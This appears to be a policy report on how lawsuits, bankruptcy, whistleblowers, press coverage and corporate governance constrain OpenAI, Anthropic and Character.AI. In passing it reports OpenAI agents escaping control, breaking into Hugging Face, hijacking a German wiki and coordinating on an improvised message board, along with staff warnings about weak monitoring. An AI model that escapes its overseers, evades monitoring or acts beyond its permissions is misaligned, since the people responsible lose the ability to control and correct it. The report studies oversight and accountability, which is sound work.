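States have an advantage over families in these lawsuits. Under a consumer protection law, a state can usually win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. It can also ask a judge to order changes to the product. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless a company can show that the AI is aligned with human values. No other demand in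 these cases directly concerns frontier development. A judge may be reluctant to impose this restriction because it has little to do with how ChatGPT talks to teenagers.

Lawsuits can cost companies far more than the fines in AI safety laws. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That payment is 15 times the largest fine the European Union could impose on OpenAI at its present revenue. But the settlement involved far more states and covered years of harm on social media, so it is a poor guide to what the eight states suing OpenAI might win.

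Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, though its settlement did not require them to. OpenAI told the states that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". Lawsuits may therefore lead companies to support a general rule.

### What the companies changed

| Date | Change | Pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI sets out planned safeguards for users in distress | The Raine suit, filed the same day; a letter from 44 attorneys general |
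| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The same, plus a review of its restructuring by two attorneys general |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | Suits by Garcia and other families; the 44 attorneys general; a new California law |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit; dozens of private suits |

OpenAI's plans of August 2025 came close in time to the Raine suit, but the suit was also major news, so we can't separate its legal effect from that of the publicity. The parental controls are harder to credit to the suit because OpenAI was trying to restructure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. That September, they told OpenAI's board in a letter that the restructuring was "subject to review", and also raised the suicides (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025).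 Losing the restructuring would probably have cost OpenAI far more than losing to one family. California's Rob Bonta said afterwards that OpenAI had brought Altman and other top people to meet him, and that he was encouraged by its response (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Character.AI gave up more than OpenAI did. About 2.1 million of its 21.6 million US accounts belonged to people who had declared an age under 18, so it was restricting its main product for nearly a tenth of its US accounts. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company called this step in many respects "more conservative than our peers". California's governor had signed the state's law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier, but that law requires measures such as break reminders and a plan for responding to suicidal users, and does not ban open-ended chats with minors.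 The lawsuits and the attorneys general therefore explain the company's decision better than the law does.

The limit was still in place a year later, but it applies only to users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. The states also warned that the limit was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

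These changes affected the safeguards on products already on sale. None of them delayed a new model.

### What was left of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems. The company said that its legal costs contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites bankruptcy papers showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, nearly twice its revenue in its best month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month.

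The families' cases ended without a verdict. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several of them in January, and the court dismissed Garcia's in October (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Garcia's suit helped to change the product but left later claimants no ruling to use on whether a chatbot can cause a suicide.

Kentucky's attorney general was the only one to sue Character.AI before it went bankrupt. The attorney general wanted an injunction, penalties and the company's profits, as Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* explains. The company had no profits to hand over, and it filed for bankruptcy before reaching agreement with other states that had been negotiating safety terms.

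At an auction in December, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. Investors had valued the business at $1 billion in 2023. The two deals would bring in about $52 million, which would have covered about six months of its recent losses. All its creditors, including anyone with an unpaid claim for harm, have to share what is left.

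The company is also selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer can generally run the same chatbot without being liable for what it did before the sale, even if the original company no longer exists. Bankruptcy law allows such sales because assets sell for more without old debts attached, leaving more for creditors.

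Forty-two attorneys general objected that the buyer of Character.AI users' chats would not have to follow the company's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). On November 30, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that minors' chats were still part of the sale. Two days later, the company gave the attorneys general one concession, announcing in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive accounts of under-18 users. The data may still include children who had registered as adults. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

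Character.AI was not a frontier developer, and it eventually turned to adapting other companies' open models. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise far more money and could pay far larger awards, but they could also do far more harm.

### Harm that lawsuits don't reach

No company can pay more in damages than it has. In the earlier example, a company that could pay only $50 billion for a $500 billion disaster had a tenth of the incentive it should have had to prevent it. Larger court awards would not help, because the company could not pay them. After a disaster that killed most people, there would be no courts to award damages.

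Many smaller harms also escape liability, because a lawsuit requires a claimant with an injury. A model that makes millions of people slightly more impulsive, or gives a terrorist a plan he never carries out, makes the world more dangerous but gives no one grounds to sue. Liability works best when harm is serious and traceable and the company can afford to pay the damages, but frontier developers' safety frameworks are mostly about harm that is neither traceable nor affordable.

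### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts in ordinary lawsuits add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse. The damages would reflect the disaster the company risked, so the company would pay for that risk before any such disaster happens, while it still exists and has money.

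In the earlier example, a month's delay lowers the chance of the $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The company could not pay $450 billion of the damage, so it leaves $4.5 billion of expected harm out of its calculation. If the delay would also prevent 100 smaller accidents that would otherwise have reached court, punitive damages of $45 million in each would make up the difference, and the delay would become worth its $1 billion cost.

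Judges would have trouble with this because they would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and experts differ enormously about it. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which Weil would not require. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If each accident in the example did $1 million of harm, the punitive damages would be 45 times the ordinary damages. A legislature could remove the requirement of malicious or reckless conduct, but not the constitutional limit.

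Weil's proposal could also make companies more secretive, since admitting to a near miss would become very expensive. It also applies only when there is a victim. The break-in at Hugging Face had one, so the proposal could apply there, but a developer whose agent escaped and was caught before it reached anyone would pay nothing.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Victims would then depend less on the assets of a bankrupt company. Insurers would also have a financial reason to inspect a developer's safety work before a release, because they would lose money if they misjudged the risk. If insurers refused to cover a model at any affordable price, the developer could not legally release it.

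Insurers set prices from past claims, however, and they have few for chatbots and none for AI catastrophes. If they can't tell careful developers from careless ones, they will charge both about the same, and an insured company may then have less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. High premiums would also hurt small developers more than large ones. The state would have to decide which capabilities require more cover, using tests that the developer does not control.

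An insurance policy that pays up to $1 billion adds little to a company's incentive to avoid a $500 billion disaster. Punitive damages are meant to provide the missing incentive, but California does not let insurers pay them. A small developer there could therefore go bankrupt before paying a large punitive award.

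## Whistleblowers and journalists

A frontier developer's own staff are the first to learn that it has cut a safety test short. OpenAI's employees have told journalists and lawmakers a lot since 2024. Their disclosures changed how the company treats departing staff and probably how much it admits about accidents, but it is hard to find a release they delayed.

### Why rules need insiders

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises four weeks of testing before each release, and the company stops after one week. Its published summary can still truthfully report that the model passed. Customers see only the model and regulators see only the summary, so nobody outside the company knows that testing was cut short. An auditor might find out, but no American state will require an audit of a frontier developer before 2028.

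Outsiders know even less about models that only the company's staff use. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before a release, which makes insiders vital to identifying them.

Tips also reduce the fine needed to deter a violation, as in the earlier two-company example. But they depend on someone being willing to risk a very well-paid job.

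### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the agreement covered even criticism based on public facts. According to Vox, admitting that the agreement existed also broke it, which helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it.

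The report came out days after two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Other former employees could have lost a lot of money by saying the same thing.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and said it would remove them from future contracts.

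OpenAI reversed itself within days, and no regulator had asked it to, so the press deserves most of the credit. But the reversal delayed no product, and if Altman was right that OpenAI had never used the threat, keeping it would have saved no money. The company had more to lose by defending the terms, since it was competing for researchers who could work elsewhere. Bullock and Arnold add that the law still allowed such contracts, so another developer could write similar ones.

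In July 2024, insiders reported that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific protections. The policy also directs reports to the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if the complaint proved correct.

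### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that about half signed anonymously and that three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted companies to support open criticism, and they wanted protection for people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

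"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI did not yet involve breaking the law. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board committee on safety.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called the company reckless but gave few details. The criticism is fair, since readers could not judge a danger that nobody described. However, the signatories were objecting to the agreements that stopped them from describing it.

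The letter seems to have influenced legislators more than OpenAI. Bullock and Arnold write that the controversy over the exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI employees needed new protection, which led to a bill in Congress. Safety staff kept leaving OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) in August that roughly 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, and that about 16 remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up".

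### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models for safety, compared with months for earlier ones. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

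Within a week, OpenAI released o3, the model at the centre of the report. It also published the version of its safety framework that lets it lower safeguards in response to a rival. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of the preparedness team, and that OpenAI had reassigned his predecessor the previous July. OpenAI had announced neither change publicly. It had probably planned the framework long before the Financial Times article, rather than in response to it, but there is also no sign that the article won any concession from OpenAI.

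The problems described in the two news reports required very different changes from OpenAI. It could drop the exit agreements with an apology and a new contract, but longer tests would have delayed a model when competition was close. No law at the time set a minimum testing period, so the Financial Times' sources could embarrass the company but had no violation to report.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

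On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its later statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published its evidence.

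The researchers published a four-page letter on October 8. In it and in separate posts, they gave their own accounts:

| Researcher | Job at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the break-in | How he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to humans | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details before sharing material |
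| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked |

Koch and his co-authors add that Wang reported the email within minutes. They also accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing so. They advocate for whistleblowers, and their accusation assumes that the researchers shared only what their jobs required, which is the main point in dispute.

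News reports add some detail to OpenAI's case. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and were not the source for an article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's Astra model is to monitor.

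Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for privacy. They also make it hard for either side to prove what the researchers wrote. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule about handling information while doing honest safety work. It would help to know what OpenAI does when an engineer outside the safety team breaks the same rule. If it usually gives a warning, the critics' suspicion would be much better supported.

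Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions, but it lacked the force of a subpoena.

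In their letter, the researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI still gives some outsiders access; four groups began work inside the company in November. The effect on employees is harder to observe because nobody can count the concerns they keep to themselves, but Forlini quotes the letter as saying that colleagues were "afraid to speak".

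Wang also said that OpenAI had pushed out others under suspicious circumstances before her and her colleagues. OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024. As in Wang's case, the detailed account of his dismissal in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* comes from the person who lost the job.

### What the law protects

The three researchers would probably not qualify for legal protection even if everything they say is true. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, explained that existing law protects Californians who report to the government or inside their company, but that he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss these employees.

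| Law | What an employee can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | A violation of any law or regulation | The government, or someone responsible inside the company |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone responsible inside the company |
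| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security; a weakness that could let someone steal model weights | The government, or someone inside the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 | A breach of EU law | The company or a regulator, and in limited cases the public |

SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent these reports and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

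The law also covers only some kinds of danger. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a model that, after some manipulation, explains very well how to build conventional explosives for a terrorist attack. LawAI was writing about a draft, but the final definition also excludes this danger, because it limits weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. An employee who reported it would need protection from another law.

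SB 53 helps employees indirectly by requiring companies to follow their published frameworks. An employee who reports a breach of the framework is therefore reporting a violation of law, and California's general whistleblower law protects them whatever their job. An OpenAI employee who thought the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 contradicted the company's framework could have gone to the attorney general, whereas an employee with the same concern about a release in 2025 could have reported only a broken promise. A vaguer framework reduces employees' protection as well as the company's legal risk.

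The federal bill would protect people who report serious dangers even when no law forbids those dangers, and contracts could not waive its protections. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Bullock and Arnold thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. By December, Transformer called new federal protection unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was more interested in a federal law that would override state rules. Even if the bill passed, it would not protect people who go to journalists or watchdog groups.

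EU law goes further and can protect someone who goes public if a regulator has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. In November 2025, the EU also opened a secure channel for reporting breaches of its AI Act. But these protections are of limited use to researchers in the United States, where most frontier developers' technical staff work.

### Protecting real secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit what staff tell outsiders. Leaked details could help someone steal a model's weights or get around its safeguards. LawAI also points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets just by hiring one of its employees. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research, including research on safety.

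OpenAI has particular reason to worry about spies. Shortly before details of the Signal chats emerged, police arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. The company can therefore hardly ignore staff who may have discussed model designs in disappearing messages.

The need to protect confidential information could not justify the exit agreements of 2024, which also banned criticism that revealed nothing confidential. A law can let an employee report a danger without publishing the details. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The proposed AI bill would give similar protection to reports of serious danger. LawAI suggests adding a government office with experience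 in handling sensitive technical information.

This would protect most secrets, but the office would also need people who understand what they receive. Much of the relevant expertise is at groups such as METR and Redwood, which is why OpenAI asked them to investigate the break-in. A legislature could let employees report to approved auditors who are bound to secrecy. California plans to have a registry of AI auditors by 2029, which it could use as a starting list.

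### Would it help to pay for tips?

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what happened to people who reported wrongdoing in fields other than AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases cover 15 industries and run from 1978 to 2020. For each case, they used news reports, interviews and academic sources to record details such as the person's motives, whom they told and what they lost by reporting. Where a fact was missing, they gave a range.

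Of the 30 whistleblowers, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. At least 13% received death threats, and about half suffered damage to their careers. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, while the prospect of money played a part in only 27% of cases. But only four reported through a legal process that could have paid them.

Half of the whistleblowers took their first report to someone outside their organisation, and at least 83% took their last report outside. This fits Transformer's observation that sources usually come to journalists as a last resort, after raising concerns informally and through official channels. A company that handles internal reports well could therefore expect fewer leaks.

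Beri and Baker acknowledge important limits to their study. Every case in it is famous and succeeded in some way. The study leaves out people who gave up or never spoke, so it cannot show how many more would report if the law protected or paid them. Beri and Baker rely on other research for their view that rewards help. They recommend rewards, protection, anonymous reporting, advice for people unsure what to do, and enough staff to read the tips.

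The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known scheme for rewarding whistleblowers. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the informant 10–30% of the money it collects. According to Bullock and Arnold, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each.

Few informants receive awards. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips. An informant's chance of an award can't be calculated from these figures, because cases take years and one person can send many tips. But the SEC has a lot of tips to sort through, and critics think its team of 30–50 people is far too small for the work.

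A bigger problem with copying the SEC's scheme for AI is that the fines can be too small. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never pass the SEC's threshold for a reward. Without the threshold, the informant would get at most $300,000. Beri and Baker cite Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who can get offers like that would hardly risk them for $300,000. A 10% share of the largest fine the EU could impose on OpenAI would be about $120 million, but the EU does not offer such rewards. Paying for tips would add little to a law with small fines, although protection and anonymity could still help.

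### What press coverage changed

Since 2024, journalists have published several inside accounts of OpenAI, and the company has responded in very different ways.

| Report | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|
| Vox on the exit agreements, May 2024 | Dropped the terms within days |
| Financial Times on shorter testing, April 2025 | Released the model within a week |
| Reuters on the hijacked German wiki, September 2026 | Told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, within a month |
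| New York Times on staff warnings, September 2026 | Said that it was committed to safety; no change clearly followed |
| Wall Street Journal on the dismissals, October 2026 | Defended its decision |

Nolan writes that OpenAI had reportedly known about the wiki for months before the story broke. If so, publicity led OpenAI to notify the 100 organisations when its own judgement and California's reporting rules had not. OpenAI was also facing investigators and reports of other incidents by then, so the notifications cannot be attributed to the wiki story alone. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

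The clearest effect of the New York Times report was to inform legislators. Casar had already written to OpenAI about the break-in, but according to Constantin, the company's August 31 reply did not mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. Members of Congress learned of the warnings from the newspaper a month later, which allowed them to raise the matter with Altman in writing in October.

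So these reports have mostly changed contracts, disclosures and the questions officials ask, and OpenAI had little money at stake in any of those. The Financial Times report dealt most directly with a release, and OpenAI went ahead with it. Fear of the next leak may make executives more careful about releases, but the public would see no evidence of that unless someone disclosed it.

Press coverage is also a poor guide to which company is most dangerous. Reporters depend on people who talk, and more people have talked about OpenAI than about other developers. A developer with loyal or frightened staff would look better in the press even if it tested its models less. Transformer reports that an AI company it does not name sent a cease-and-desist letter to a group campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

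### Should safety researchers leave?

Some employees have decided that they can do more good from outside. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

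The argument for leaving is that safety researchers help a company they cannot control. Their work makes its products easier to sell, and their presence reassures customers and officials. By resigning, they withdraw both and can criticise the company more freely. This sometimes seems to have an effect. Days after Coxon's warning, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and in November Anthropic delayed its next model after several prominent researchers had broken with the company. But Anthropic was under other pressure both times, and Amodei may already have been planning the essay.

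People who stay can argue that if they left, the company would replace them with someone less careful. They also see problems early enough to do something about them. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' improvised message board in May 2026, when no outsider could have. This argument resembles Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the front of the race, and it has the same weakness, because noticing a danger helps only if executives listen. According to the New York Times, executives didn't listen when two employees warned them about monitoring.

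OpenAI's experience does not strongly support either side. About half of its staff working on long-term safety left in 2024, but the company did not visibly slow its releases. Some of those who left joined competitors. Leike could continue his safety research at Anthropic, but his work there also strengthened another company competing to build AI. Moving to a company with a better reputation may only postpone the problem. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned earlier in 2026 and wrote that it was difficult to make sure principles guided what an organisation did, according to 10News.

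How much influence employees give up by leaving an AI company probably depends on their job. Someone who can block a launch, or who explains the company's systems to outside investigators, gives up much more than someone whose warnings executives routinely ignore.

What employees do before they leave also matters. At least 77% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study reported while they still worked for the organisation. A resignation letter can warn millions of readers in general terms, but an attorney general needs specifics such as a date, a test result or an internal message, which a former employee can usually no longer look up.

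## Company structure and investors

An employee's warning about safety helps only if someone with authority over the executives will act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic set up unusual legal structures that give some of this authority to people who are supposed to put a public purpose first. These structures can bind a company only if executives and investors can't bypass them when complying becomes expensive.

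### Three legal forms

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Founders who want to protect a purpose other than profit can change who elects the directors or what the directors must consider.

| Form | Who appoints the company's directors | Who can sue to protect the purpose | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's board | Mainly state attorneys general, who supervise charities | Any decision, by replacing directors; releases, through a safety committee |
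| Public benefit corporation (both companies) | Shareholders, unless the company's charter gives the power to someone else | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Nothing by itself |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | The trustees choose four of seven | Depends on the trust agreement | Management's plans, by replacing a majority of the board |

Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Shareholders can sue if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% would cost $25 billion. Worried citizens could pool their money to buy $2 million of Anthropic's listed shares, but they would probably lose the case. Courts accept directors' informed and disinterested decisions about how to balance profit and purpose,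 unless no person of sound judgement would approve them. An investor who sued over a costly safety delay would face the same obstacle. Public benefit corporation status therefore protects directors who choose safety but does little to make them choose it.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

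OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and the investors had no vote on the decision. But the board couldn't make the dismissal last, because most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board would then have controlled a company with few researchers.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. The board never gave staff a detailed public reason to side with it, and employees might have been less united if the directors had pointed to a dangerous model.

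### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have kept a stake and concentrated on charitable grants. The Not For Private Gain coalition petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* names Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, as one of the organisers.

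The two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI's restructuring plan because a charity can't simply hand its assets to private investors. OpenAI needed them not to object, since the restructuring was meant to clear the way for an eventual public offering, as LAist reported. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

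This is one of the better cases for public policy, because OpenAI gave up something it wanted and the officials could have taken it to court. The coalition's share of the credit is harder to judge. In October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, so the investigation began well before the coalition's first letter in April 2025. The letters may still have shown the officials which powers to insist on.

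OpenAI's investors also gained a great deal when the company removed the cap on their returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a major loss for the public but said it preserved the nonprofit's authority over safety.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from Delaware. These are the ones that matter most for releases:

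| Condition | What is known about its use |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | It has added two directors, both of whom sit on both boards |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' money | No public case |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own thresholds | The chair testified to two formal requests for delay |
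| Within a year, one director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026 |
| The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its own control | No notice has become public |
| The company reports publicly each year on progress towards its mission | The first report fell due around October 2026 |

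California can enforce its agreement with OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, but employees, customers and the Not For Private Gain coalition cannot. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Terms that set a date or name a post are the easiest to enforce. In early September, the coalition complained that OpenAI still had no second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was appointed to that role before the deadline, although he also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

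The rule about considering only the mission would be much harder to enforce. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", and a court would have to establish why directors voted as they did. The rule also applies only to directors, while executives make most daily decisions, such as how to respond to the two employees who warned about poor monitoring.

The safety committee has the most direct power over a release. When the settlement came out, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter's later testimony about the two delays, which he said nobody had resisted, is evidence against this. But the committee has had its authority since September 2024, so it may have requested the delays before the settlement.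 The settlement made that authority harder to remove, because OpenAI must now warn California about any material change to it.

The committee also has to find out about a danger before it can act. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the agents' earlier escapes before the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two newest members of both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

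The settlement also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles. In the charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI could lose its whole business by keeping this promise. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

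### The dispute over OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI denies the Financial Times' report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. If some staff moved elsewhere and kept running the same tests, both accounts could be partly right. Not For Private Gain also says that the head of safety systems announced their departure that month, days before the break-in.

OpenAI was then preparing for a public offering, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. A company about to sell shares has reason to favour teams that bring in revenue, but nothing public shows that investors asked for the change. OpenAI had already lost or moved safety leaders in 2024 and 2025, so the planned offering is at best a partial explanation.

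The attorneys general could do little about a reorganisation like this under the settlement. The California agreement protects the committee's power to halt a release, but doesn't mention the employees who would tell the committee when to do so.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this independence lets them balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

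Before the company listed its shares in November 2026, it added a second centre of power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the other three directors |
| A | Public shareholders and others, including the founders | The remaining 49.9% |
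| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders' voting share lapses if fewer than three of them remain at their company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

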